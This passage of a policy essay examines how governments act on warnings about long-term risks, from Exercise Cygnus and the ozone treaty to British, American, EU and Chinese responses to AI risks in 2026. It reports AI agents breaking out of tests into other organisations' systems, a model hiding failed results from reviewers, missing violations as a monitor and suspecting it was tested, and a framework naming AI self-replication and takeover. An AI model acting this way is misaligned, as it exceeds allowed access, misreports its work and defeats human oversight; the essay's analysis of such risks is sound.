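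Simulated crises also can't reliably show how leaders would behave with lives and careers at stake. Players might take more risks than real leaders because nobody dies if they are wrong, or they might be more cautious. In almost every game of Intelligence Rising, at least one team championed AI safety, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that this could reflect the players' own beliefs. Since nobody knows which effect is larger, organisers can't simply adjust the results to correct for them.

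The facilitators thought playing could greatly change people's beliefs about AI, but they based this on talking to players during and just after the games. A government could measure something more useful by timing how long officials take to order the shutdown, then repeating the exercise six months later with a different scenario and different officials. If the time falls from 18 hours to six, the government has probably fixed something. If it doesn't, the first exercise may have produced only a report, as some pandemic exercises did before Covid.

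## When warnings about earlier long-term risks led to action

In October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of a flu pandemic in Britain. It produced 22 lessons, but by June 2020, when Covid-19 had already killed tens of thousands of people in the country, the government had still not fully acted on 14 of them. Governments did much better with the ozone layer, even though the warning about it was much less certain than the one from Cygnus. Two chemists warned in 1974 that common industrial gases would damage the layer, and in 1987 two dozen countries agreed to halve their use of the worst ones.

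### Ozone, 1974 to 1987

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-flammable gases that manufacturers put in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California, Irvine, worked out that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules because it comes out of each reaction unchanged. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes skin cancer and cataracts.

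Nobody had yet observed any ozone loss, and estimates of future loss varied widely. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone layer. Its estimate rose to about 16% in 1979, then fell to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984. A minister who read only the 1984 report could reasonably have concluded that the problem was going away.

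The first steps to reduce CFC use were cheap because pumps and other propellants worked about as well in sprays and often cost less. Many Americans stopped buying CFC sprays, and in 1978 the US government banned most of them. CFCs in refrigerators were harder to replace, and growth in uses other than sprays gradually cancelled out the reduction.

In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that it could reasonably expect to damage the ozone layer and endanger health, so the agency didn't have to wait for proof. The Reagan administration let the matter drop, but an environmental group sued, and the settlement required the agency to decide by 1987. Dror would have called the law a metapolicy, and it worked even though officials didn't want to act.

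In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third, which no model had predicted. The next year DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, endorsed international limits. It had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980 because nobody would pay more for them while CFCs were legal. Now it said it could supply them within about five years if regulation created a market. It also preferred a treaty to an American law that would not bind its foreign competitors.

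People still disagree about how much the ozone hole mattered. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* that the negotiators didn't rely on it, because scientists didn't confirm that chlorine was responsible until after the signing. But the negotiators all knew about the hole, and it's hard to believe that it had no effect on them.

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. It also restricted trade with countries that did not join and required members to review the limits at least every four years. The first version was too weak to stop chlorine from building up, but members soon tightened it to a full phase-out by 1996.

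Whether this counts as early action depends on the comparison. The European Environment Agency has listed CFCs and asbestos as dangers that people identified too late to avoid irreversible harm. One common CFC lasts about 100 years on average in the atmosphere, so about 61% of it ($e^{-50/100}$) remains 50 years after release. Compared with having no treaty, the results look excellent. The Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites a United Nations estimate that action from 1987 avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts.

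### Exercise Cygnus and Covid-19

British ministers had many warnings about pandemics. The first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), quotes an official briefing that put the annual chance of a flu pandemic at 3%, with 750,000 deaths in a reasonable worst case. At that rate, the chance of at least one pandemic in ten years is $1 - 0.97^{10}$, or about 26%.

The players in Exercise Cygnus held four simulated meetings of the government's crisis committee, starting in the seventh week of a fictional pandemic that would infect up to half the population. They found that hospitals and care homes couldn't expand enough to cope and that departments had planned separately. Some participants relied on their memory of the mild swine flu of 2009 instead of reading the plans. The exercise report concluded that Britain's preparations were not sufficient for a severe pandemic.

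Ministers discussed the results in February 2017. They agreed that officials should consider asking non-essential workers to stay at home, plan for different kinds of pandemic, and look at more radical ways to control transmission. They also set up a board of officials to do this work, but the board's plan left out all three ideas.

The board missed its deadline to finish by early 2018. It didn't meet for a year from November 2018, while the government moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. Several witnesses blamed those preparations for the delay, but Hallett concluded that the board would have finished late anyway. The ministerial committee that had ordered the work never met again. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that he had found the board's existence reassuring.

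The government completed some of the work, including a draft emergency law. Ministers also argued that preparing for Brexit had helped, because the government had recruited about 15,000 staff it could redeploy and had learned more about its medical supply chains. But the work on care homes was unfinished, and counting completed lessons gives the care of frail people the same weight as a draft law.

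The more serious problem was that the lessons concerned the wrong disease. The government's risk assessment described one worst case for flu and another for any other new infection:

| Worst case in the 2019 assessment | Deaths | People infected or otherwise harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Flu pandemic | 820,000 | 32.8 million |
| Any other new infectious disease | 200 | 2,000 |

Officials based the second row on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003, which Britain had largely escaped. They had good reason to put flu first, since experts across the Western world considered it the greatest threat. But no scenario covered a coronavirus that spread as widely as flu. The official in charge of the assessments said her team lacked the capacity to plan for several kinds of pandemic.

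Britain's flu plan assumed that the virus would spread whatever the government did, so officials prepared to treat the sick and manage the dead. Exercise Cygnus began in week seven of a simulated outbreak and never tested whether anyone could stop it. Even if the government had acted on all 22 lessons from the exercise, it would still have had no system for testing and tracing people on a large scale.

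Exercise Alice, a small UK rehearsal in February 2016, simulated 50 cases of MERS, which, like Covid-19, is caused by a coronavirus. The participants asked how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people during its MERS outbreak the year before. They agreed on 12 actions, including a paper on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. Nobody was given responsibility for any of the 12, and officials never completed those two.

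Hallett judged that Britain would have been far better prepared if it had acted on its exercises. This is probably true, but the plans may have mattered less than the inquiry suggests. In *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, Boyd and Wilson (2021) point out that New Zealand's plans had also centred on flu, and that its leaders hadn't considered the border closure and managed quarantine they came to rely on. New Zealand improvised well, helped by being a remote island. South Korea and Taiwan had laboratories and quarantine arrangements ready, largely because they had recently suffered real outbreaks.

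| | Ozone | Pandemics in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A hypothesis in 1974, with no observed damage until 1985 | SARS in 2003 and Cygnus in 2016; experts agreed that a pandemic would come, but not when |
| Lead time | 13 years from warning to treaty | Over three years from Cygnus, and more than 16 from the first SARS exercise |
| Who paid for action | CFC producers and their customers | Taxpayers, with other urgent work competing for the same staff |
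| Substitutes | Cheap for sprays, and within reach for most other uses | No substitute for spare beds, laboratories and staff, which might stand idle for years |
| What finally moved decision-makers | A legal deadline, the ozone hole and support from the largest producer | The pandemic |

Two cases can't establish a rule, especially when they are famous for opposite outcomes. But the strength of the evidence doesn't explain why these two differed. Action on ozone was cheap at first and became profitable for some of the companies that had opposed it. Nobody stood to profit from spare hospital capacity, and voters give politicians little credit for preparedness.

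### Why warnings look clearer afterwards

Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at RAND, explained in *Pearl Harbor* (1962) why missed warnings look obvious in hindsight. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for months before the attack of December 1941. In one of them, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu exactly where warships were moored. That message now looks like a warning of the bombing, but at the time Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, and much of the evidence pointed to an attack on Southeast Asia or the Soviet Union. The army commander in Hawaii worried about sabotage, so he parked his planes close together to make them easier to guard, which also made them easier to bomb.

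Wohlstetter called the relevant evidence "signals" and everything else "noise". After an attack, people forget the noise because it turned out not to matter. The evidence on ozone also included a lot of noise. The Academy's estimates of ozone loss were falling just before the hole appeared. A NASA satellite had recorded the low values over Antarctica, but its software had flagged them as possible errors.

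Her argument is a weaker excuse in the case of Cygnus, because the British government had commissioned the exercise and received a report that stated the main conclusion plainly. Officials did not have to pick it out from other information. They did have a lot to distract them, including at least 32 emergencies since 2009 that had drawn staff from other work. Swine flu had also been mild, and an international index had ranked Britain among the world's best-prepared countries.

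Famous cases also mislead people about how often warnings are right. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* summarises the agency's 2001 collection of missed warnings, whose editors asked every contributor when the first credible scientific warning had appeared. That question is reasonable for a case like asbestos, but it ensured that every disaster in the collection would have a warning.

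Suppose governments receive 100 warnings with similar evidence behind them, and five come true. They ignore 80, including four of the five that come true. A historian who studies those four disasters will find an ignored warning before each one, and may conclude that governments should have listened. She won't come across the 76 ignored warnings that led to nothing. If officials couldn't tell the warnings apart, acting on all of them would make sense only if each disaster did more than 20 times as much damage as it cost to act on one warning. A pandemic might well do that much damage, but she couldn't work that out from the list of disasters alone.

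### How often alarms are false

The European Environment Agency acknowledged this gap and included a chapter on false alarms in its second volume. For that chapter, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry and campaign groups. They found 88 cases that someone had called over-regulation.

They accepted a case as a false alarm only if it met two conditions. A government must have imposed a measure to reduce the risk, and later evidence must have shown with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. Just four of the 88 cases passed:

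- In 1971 the US agriculture department had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a crop disease to return.
- In 1976 the US government tried to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu.
- In 1977 it required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener.
- American regulators were slow to allow food producers to kill germs with radiation.

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. Most of the others were alarms that no government had acted on, cases where critics had looked at only one of several dangers, or cases where reducing one risk would have increased another.

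Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their review shows that critics of regulation often pick bad examples. But the 88 cases are a collection of complaints, not a sample of precautionary rules, so finding four false alarms among them doesn't show that only about 5% of such rules are mistaken. If one counts only the four false alarms and the 29 or so real risks, the share of false alarms is about 12%. If half of the unsettled cases also turned out to be harmless, it would be about 30%.

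The definition also leaves out some serious mistakes. Fears about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine led many British parents to refuse it, but governments kept recommending it, so the case doesn't count. A risk that exists but is much smaller than people feared counts as real. Acid rain counted as real because it had damaged certain sensitive forests, though critics had mostly claimed that the danger was exaggerated.

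Acting on a warning can be a good decision even if the threat never arrives. In January 1976 a new flu strain made 12 soldiers ill at an army base in New Jersey, killing one. It resembled the strain that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and scientists believed that new strains always caused major epidemics. President Ford committed $135 million to vaccination. The 1968 pandemic had cost the country $3.9 billion, so if vaccination could prevent half of such a loss, the programme was worth its price as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 7%. The pandemic never came, but 40 million people were vaccinated and the programme caused some deaths.

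The officials' more specific mistake was failing to weigh stockpiling the vaccine against using it immediately. One member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The committee never properly discussed this, although some members apparently talked about it during a break. They thought distribution would take too long and people would die waiting. They may have been right, but the four options that went to the government didn't include a stockpile, so nobody compared the harm from a delay with the risk of vaccinating 200 million people unnecessarily.

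### Two standing foresight bodies

Dror's look-out units were meant to keep attention on the future between crises. The US Congress and the Finnish parliament both set up similar units, with very different results.

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on the likely effects of new technology. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, oversaw the office, which worked mainly on requests from congressional committees. Its staff usually set out several options without recommending one. They published about 750 reports, many of which took more than a year to complete.

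Some of these reports had a visible effect. In 1983 the office found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees, and members of Congress drew on its work before restricting the practice in 1988. In its studies of missile defence, the office questioned whether President Reagan's plans would work. These studies were also influential, but they convinced some Republicans that the office was hostile to them.

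Republicans won both houses of Congress in the 1994 elections and closed the office the following year. It cost only about $22 million a year, but Republicans had promised to cut government spending and wanted to start with Congress itself. Critics also said that the office's reports came too late for many votes and that Congress could get advice elsewhere. The office's users were mostly committee chairs, many of whom had just lost their positions. Congress stopped funding the office but never repealed the law that created it.

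Finland's parliament set up its Committee for the Future in 1993, during a severe recession, and made it permanent in 2000. Its 17 members are MPs from government and opposition parties. The government sends parliament a report on the long-term future once each term, and the committee drafts parliament's reply. It also studies new technology and advises other committees, but it doesn't normally handle bills or the budget.

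This arrangement has helped the body to last, since it costs little, has a regular task and includes every large party. However, it is hard to name a law that it changed. Its supporters can argue that it teaches politicians to think further ahead, which is plausible but difficult to measure. It may also have survived because it seldom gets in anyone's way, whereas the American office upset people partly because its work was useful.

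Boyd and Wilson found similar trade-offs when they compared possible bodies for New Zealand. A parliamentary committee can last because it is part of parliament, but its members have their own political agendas. Governments can ignore or abolish an independent commission. A series of reports on risk by New Zealand's chief science adviser stopped when his term ended and the government changed. Boyd and Wilson preferred a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks, perhaps working with a committee, with guaranteed funding and a legal duty to report. That might protect the office, but ministers could still fail to act on its reports.

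### What carries over to AI

Almost all the administrative failures after Cygnus could also follow an AI exercise. It can end with a list of actions assigned to nobody and a board whose existence reassures ministers. Hallett recommended that governments publish a report within three months of each exercise and, within six months, a plan naming who will do what. This recommendation applies to any type of emergency. Officials could also repeat the mistake made about flu if they plan in detail for a familiar kind of cyberattack and assume that every other AI crisis will be small.

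The ozone case is only partly comparable to AI. Few large companies produced CFCs, just as few develop the most advanced AI, and a common rule made it easier for each producer to accept limits. But DuPont could sell another gas that did the same job. No one knows how to make a safe substitute that does everything a dangerous AI system can do, and customers may value a narrower one less. CFC producers also competed for ordinary profits and did not fear that a rival with better refrigerants would dominate the world, so their enmity, in the race model's terms, was low.

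The chemicals also stayed the same between 1974 and 1987, so scientists could spend 13 years improving their estimates and diplomats could write a list of gases. The Montreal Protocol has reviews every four years. Over four years, AI task horizons would grow about 4,000-fold if they doubled every four months, and more than 100-fold if they doubled every seven. A review of AI rules would probably have to start when systems reach a stated capability, rather than on a fixed date. Fast change also strengthens the objection to the vaccine stockpile of 1976, since a government that prepares emergency powers and waits for a clear sign may not have time to use them.

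That sign may also be harder to recognise. Scientists had measured ozone over Antarctica since the 1950s, in units that everyone accepted, and the hole appeared while there was still time to prevent much worse damage. AI has no single measure comparable to ozone levels. Two people can agree that a system passed a test for dangerous skills and still disagree about whether anyone will be harmed. An AI accident that did limited damage might settle some of these arguments, but people could also take it as evidence that they were already well prepared, as they did with the swine flu of 2009.

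## What governments have done with warnings about AI

Britain has studied the long-term risks of AI more than most countries have, and it has published enough to show what came before each decision. If a warning caused a decision, the warning should have come first, and ministers probably cited it as a reason. The decision should also address the danger described in the warning, not just the most recent problem. These checks can mislead, because officials may have warned ministers privately long before anyone published a warning.

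### Britain before the incidents

In October 2023, a week before the summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government published three papers on the risks of advanced AI. In one of them, on risks up to 2025, it predicted that generative AI would mainly increase the speed and scale of existing threats rather than create new ones. The AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in November to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks. The papers contributed little to its creation, because it grew out of a taskforce that ministers had announced in April with £100 million in funding.

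Setting up the taskforce still took foresight, because no advanced AI system had yet caused a disaster. The nearest thing to a trigger was OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which did little harm but showed ministers what the technology could do. The taskforce is probably the best British example of a government acting on AI before an accident. It was also an easy decision, since it cost taxpayers little and placed no duties on companies.

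It is harder to find a decision that AISI's research caused. When the institute published its first report on trends in AI, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that it was helping the government understand AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact", according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But DIGIT notes that the institute didn't intend the report to recommend policies. Others had to meet Dror's fourth condition, that somebody in government should want the findings.

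In October 2025 the head of MI5, the domestic security service, named losing control of AI as a potential future risk, according to the House of Lords Library. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* reports that when a member of the Lords raised his warning in January 2026, the government's position was that existing regulators would deal with AI, informed by the findings of the AI Security Institute (AISI). In February a parliamentarian asked what mechanisms coordinated preparations for a loss of control across departments. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied by pointing to AISI's research and saying that many experts took the possibility seriously. AISI published a report in May on whether AI systems would become harder to oversee, and the new scenarios followed in June.

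A parliamentary committee had asked for a comprehensive AI law. On 20 November 2026, the British government told the committee that specialist regulators would continue to play their part. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) adds that there is still no timetable for a law. Ten months of warnings had led to no publicly visible change in the government's position on such a law.

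### The measures of October 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke out of tests and into other organisations' computers. In a letter of 4 September published by the UK Parliament, the chair of one of its committees asked ministers whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient after one of these incidents.

Narayan (2026) announced the UK government's response on 12 October in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. AISI and two other bodies would work out how to contain incidents involving AI agents. The government would use advanced AI to find weaknesses in its own computer systems, building on pilots that had found and fixed more than 1,000. It would also consider changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then in the House of Lords. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government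 Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that an existing monitoring service had cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight.

The incidents best explain the October measures, although Britain had also gained new scenarios and, in July, a new prime minister since Narayan's answer in March. Narayan told reporters that an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government website "should concern us", according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns*. The measures also concentrated on cyberattacks and runaway agents, the kinds of incident that had already occurred. A long summary of the announcement from WAM (2026), the United Arab Emirates' news agency, describes measures that build on the pilots and doesn't mention the scenarios.

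Earlier foresight still improved the response, because AISI already employed people who could work on containing agents. A government without such an institute would have had to recruit them first.

Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, was unimpressed. She told ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Even incident reporting, the most modest proposal, was only under consideration, and might apply only to the victims of an incident. The table compares the promises with the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), which came out seven weeks later:

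| Promise on 12 October | Position on 30 November |
|---|---|
| Use advanced AI to strengthen the government's cyber defences | The Budget added £500 million for such defences, for testing AI models, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils |
| Consider stronger protections in the Cyber Bill | The government will add a commitment to review whether the bill's rules should cover its own services |
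| Look at how organisations can report serious incidents and near misses | The bill requires reports of serious attacks within 24 hours, but puts the duty on essential services and their suppliers, not on AI developers |
| Publish a National Cyber Action Plan "soon" | Due on 9 December |

Polo's criticism has mostly held up. The government has added money and a date for its plan, but AI developers still have no new duty. The 24-hour rule was already in the bill before Narayan spoke.

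AISI's access to AI models also depends on goodwill. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and the Liberal Democrats' leader asked Burnham about it in parliament, as AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* recounts. The Trump administration had blocked testers outside America from examining the newest American models. It relented after Narayan lobbied it, and AISI resumed its tests. But AISI has no legal right to see the models, so a foreign president can still shut it out, and may do so when its warnings matter most.

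The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. One is that nobody has the power to stop a dangerous release and nobody has defined how much risk is acceptable. The committee, a group of MPs from three parties, also pointed out that AISI isn't a regulator. If it became one and could fine companies, they might hide things from it that they would tell a research institute. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described AISI as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grew.

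### AISI's letter and the Manchester Compact

AISI's 29 November letter to Burnham was mainly about companies using AI to build more AI. In *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, Faisal (2026) quotes AISI's directors as saying they know of no method that ensures a model "consistently acts as its developers intend".

Much of their evidence came from the companies. Anthropic reported that its models led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. According to Inc. Russia, the average OpenAI researcher now directs AI agents that do nearly six eight-hour workdays of work each day, up from about half a workday at the start of the year. The amount of work rose about twelvefold, but useful results may not have risen as much.

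The directors were also worried about partial automation. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work. AISI's tests suggest that this checking could fail. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers. When the model reviewed transcripts itself, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also see a chain of thought (a model's written reasoning). In 85% of runs, it suspected that it was being tested, so its behaviour in tests may not predict its behaviour elsewhere.

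The directors also cautioned that a shortage of computing power or new training data could slow progress, and that AI systems may continue to struggle with ambiguous results. Nobody outside the companies has audited the figures on AI-led research.

Burnham's plan for an international agreement, which he calls the Manchester Compact, predates this letter. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 22 September, more than two months before the letter, that he planned to broker one. By 28 September, several heads of state had also jointly called for control of advanced AI, and *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) responded by asking for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement. Burnham asked AISI to publish its letter on the afternoon he presented his plans, so he may have wanted it partly to support a decision he had already made.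 AISI could have given him similar advice privately during the summer, but no published document shows that it did.

The letter may have had more influence on the details. On 30 November Burnham concentrated on AI that improves itself, announced a Cabinet committee on AI with himself in the chair, and offered AISI's expertise to other countries. He also set out four principles for the compact:

- people must be able to control AI systems and step in when they go wrong
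- developers must be open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts must be able to check how developers manage risks
- AI must benefit the public

Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats* reports that in October Narayan quoted a warning from the National Cyber Security Centre that AI would make intrusions more effective. But Burnham ordered a review of every department's defences only after the attack on the work and pensions ministry. He told MPs that the centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* notes that he gave no breakdown. Some of the increase could have come from victims looking harder for signs of AI.

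Burnham hopes to sign the compact at a summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. If task horizons double every four months, they will by then be eight times as long as when AISI wrote its letter. The institute planned to publish draft international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, but Inc. Russia describes the standards as voluntary.

On 4 December King Charles launched a set of AI principles at Buckingham Palace, with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others present. They include the idea that developers and the organisations using their systems should share responsibility for foreseeable harms. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the principles were not designed to shape future regulation. By that date, Britain had a new committee, more money for defences and a proposal for other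 countries to discuss, but still no law limiting what an AI developer may build.

### How late a government can find out

The Australian breach happened in June, about four months before Narayan used it to argue for stronger British defences. Carrillo (2026) reports in *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event* that an OpenAI agent was researching health statistics when it accessed files on a government portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government says it knows of no access to personal medical records and has no evidence of wider damage.

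Before a government can respond to an incident like this, the developer has to notice what its agent did and tell someone. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

Laws on incident reporting mostly govern the time between discovering an incident and reporting it. In a hypothetical case, an AI agent breaks into a British government portal, the developer discovers this after 70 days, and it takes another 20 days to tell the government. A duty to report within 24 hours of discovery would cut the total from 90 days to 71. Any deadline that runs from discovery leaves the time before discovery unchanged. To shorten that time, the government could require developers to keep records of what their agents do and search those records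 regularly. It could also monitor its own websites for unusual activity, which would help even if the developer were abroad and ignored British law.

The same delay matters more for AI self-improvement. Companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before releasing them, so a government that learns about a model at its launch could be a generation of models behind.

### The United States

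On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. Both the accord and the British measures two weeks later followed incidents that summer.

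An outside auditor could still be useful, particularly if it publishes its findings. The accord's weakness is that a company can ignore an awkward finding with no penalty beyond bad publicity.

Trump has rejected international guardrails, writing in September that the only one AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Associated Press (2026) contrasts Burnham's warning with Trump's priority of winning the AI race against China, which Trump treats as a matter of national and economic security. He reasons like a leader with high enmity in the race model. If he is right that China would overtake America during a slowdown and use its lead badly, strict limits would be much more harmful than they appear from London. But in the same model, mutual fear makes both sides take more risks, which is the usual argument for an agreement.

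Competition with China is a weaker reason for spending little on testing. Associated Press reports that the federal testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the budget of Britain's AISI. Matching AISI would cost another $70 million or so and wouldn't require any company to slow down. Better tests might even help America stay ahead by revealing flaws in its models before an enemy finds them. Other American agencies also study AI, so the centre's budget understates the government's total effort. Still, the difference in budgets suggests that the British and American governments reached different decisions from much the same information, since most of the companies AISI wants to test are American.

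### The European Union

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before most politicians had heard of large language models, so it was an early attempt to act on risks before they caused harm. But many of the harms it addressed, such as bias in hiring software, had already happened.

| Stage | Date | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | November 2022 | 19 |
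| The Act enters into force | August 2024 | 39 |
| Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | 51 |
| The Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 63 |
| Duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | December 2027, postponed from August 2026 | 79 |
| Duties begin for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | August 2028, postponed from August 2027 | 87 |

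The EU's 2021 draft contained no separate duties for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT. Legislators began discussing such duties in 2022 and wrote most of the detailed rules after ChatGPT became popular. The EU's head start had therefore not prepared it for the technology that would soon matter most, but it gave legislators a bill to amend, which was probably quicker than starting again.

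Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Britain's committee of MPs found that Britain lacked powers of this sort. It is too early to know how well the Commission will use them.

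The Act also has a sensible way to update its rules. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ calculations. Unlike California's SB 1047, it lets officials change that threshold without a new law.

The EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026 through an amending law (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review). A major reason was that the technical standards for compliance weren't ready. This supports the view of Ojanen and colleagues' panel that implementation matters more than wording. The delay also shows that the earlier illustration of lead time, which assumed 36 months for a law, was optimistic for this part of the Act. At a doubling time of seven months, task horizons would grow about 2,500-fold in 79 months, though that growth matters less for a fairly stable problem such as biased hiring.

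### China

China's cabinet, the State Council, published the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* in 2017. The plan mostly concerns economic growth and world leadership in AI by 2030, but it also calls for "forward-looking prevention" of risks. It set a 2025 target for initial AI laws, ethical norms and the ability to assess and control AI's security.

The government then made narrow rules in quick succession. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, on synthetic media in January 2023, and on generative AI services in August 2023. The last set took effect four months after the draft and less than nine months after ChatGPT came out. This resembles the fast version of Lindblom's small steps. That speed depended on a political system without competitive elections or an independent legislature, so other countries can't simply copy it.

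The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require some providers to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms, and require generated content to uphold "core socialist values". They exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China. The rules are therefore much better suited to controlling what a chatbot tells people than to overseeing a company that uses AI privately to build better AI.

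Chinese officials have thought about more distant dangers. The *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), from a national standards committee, lists a future risk that AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans. But the framework is voluntary guidance, with no penalties. As in Britain, the binding rules dealt with problems that were already familiar. China doesn't publish the internal arguments behind its rules, so the published texts don't show whether any forecast or exercise influenced the leadership.

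### What national AI strategies can show

More than 60 countries had published AI strategies by 2025. In *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, Azin and Zandhessami (2025) studied a small sample of these strategies to see how well governments' goals, foresight methods and policy tools fitted together. They found that 80% of the sampled strategies used expert panels and 25% used the Delphi method.

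The paper gives its sample size only as "15–20" strategies. If the percentages are exact, the sample must have been 20, since only that number in the range turns both percentages into whole numbers of countries. In that case, 16 strategies used expert panels and five used Delphi. One more country using Delphi would have raised that method's share from 25% to 30%, so the figures are a rough guide at best.

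Naming a method in a strategy doesn't show that anyone used it to make a decision. Most governments consult a committee of experts before publishing a strategy, and can call it an expert panel whether it met once or 20 times. A count of the methods named in strategies would include an excellent Delphi study even if it began after the minister had chosen the policies, and would miss a private exercise that changed a ministry's plans but was never mentioned.

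To show that foresight work affected a strategy, researchers would need earlier drafts of the strategy, the dates of the foresight work, and the names of policies that officials changed because of it. Azin and Zandhessami cite earlier research that found foresight exercises in several European countries influenced research funding priorities but had little effect on regulation. This is plausible because a ministry can usually redirect a research grant without passing a law or angering companies.

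### Whether governments should wait

Some people would defend these governments' slowness because AISI's directors are highly uncertain about their own warning and nobody has seen recursive self-improvement happen. Rules written now may also target the wrong thing, as the first draft of the AI Act partly did. Delaying a useful technology does harm that is easy to overlook. For example, a patient who dies because a drug arrived two years late won't appear in any report on AI incidents. Delay could also postpone economic gains, and the OECD's *AI's potential futures* cites predictions that AI will raise global output by between 1% and 7% by 2033.

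The British committee puts AI's potential benefit at up to £38 billion of extra output a year. Suppose strict rules reduced that by 5%, or £1.9 billion. If their only benefit were to prevent a £50 billion blackout, they would have to lower its annual chance by at least 3.8 percentage points to be worthwhile. If a duty to report incidents reduced the extra output by 0.1%, or £38 million, lowering the chance by less than 0.1 percentage points would be enough. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger for limits on development than for measures that help governments find out what is happening.

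The committee also argues that safeguards can increase the benefits of AI, because people and businesses won't adopt systems they don't trust. This is reasonable up to a point. A few well-publicised accidents could put customers off, but many people use products they say they don't trust.

Waiting is valuable mainly because a government can learn in the meantime. But the British government has no right to examine unreleased models and doesn't require developers to report incidents, so it relies on what companies choose to tell it or what victims discover. According to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, AISI's directors also warned that the signs of recursive self-improvement may appear only after it has begun. A government that waits for unmistakable evidence might get it too late to act on it.

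Rules on AI may become outdated, so governments should be able to change them easily, as the EU can with its training threshold. That risk is a less convincing reason to have no AI rules, since a government's existing rules are becoming outdated too. A government that decides to wait could at least say what would change its mind. For example, it might promise to introduce a prepared bill within 30 days if any developer reported that AI was leading more than half of its research. Anthropic's figure was already 26% in August, so the bill would have to be ready soon. Companies might also change how they measure their research to avoid the law, so outside auditors would need to check the figure.

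## What AI developers have done with their own thresholds and forecasts

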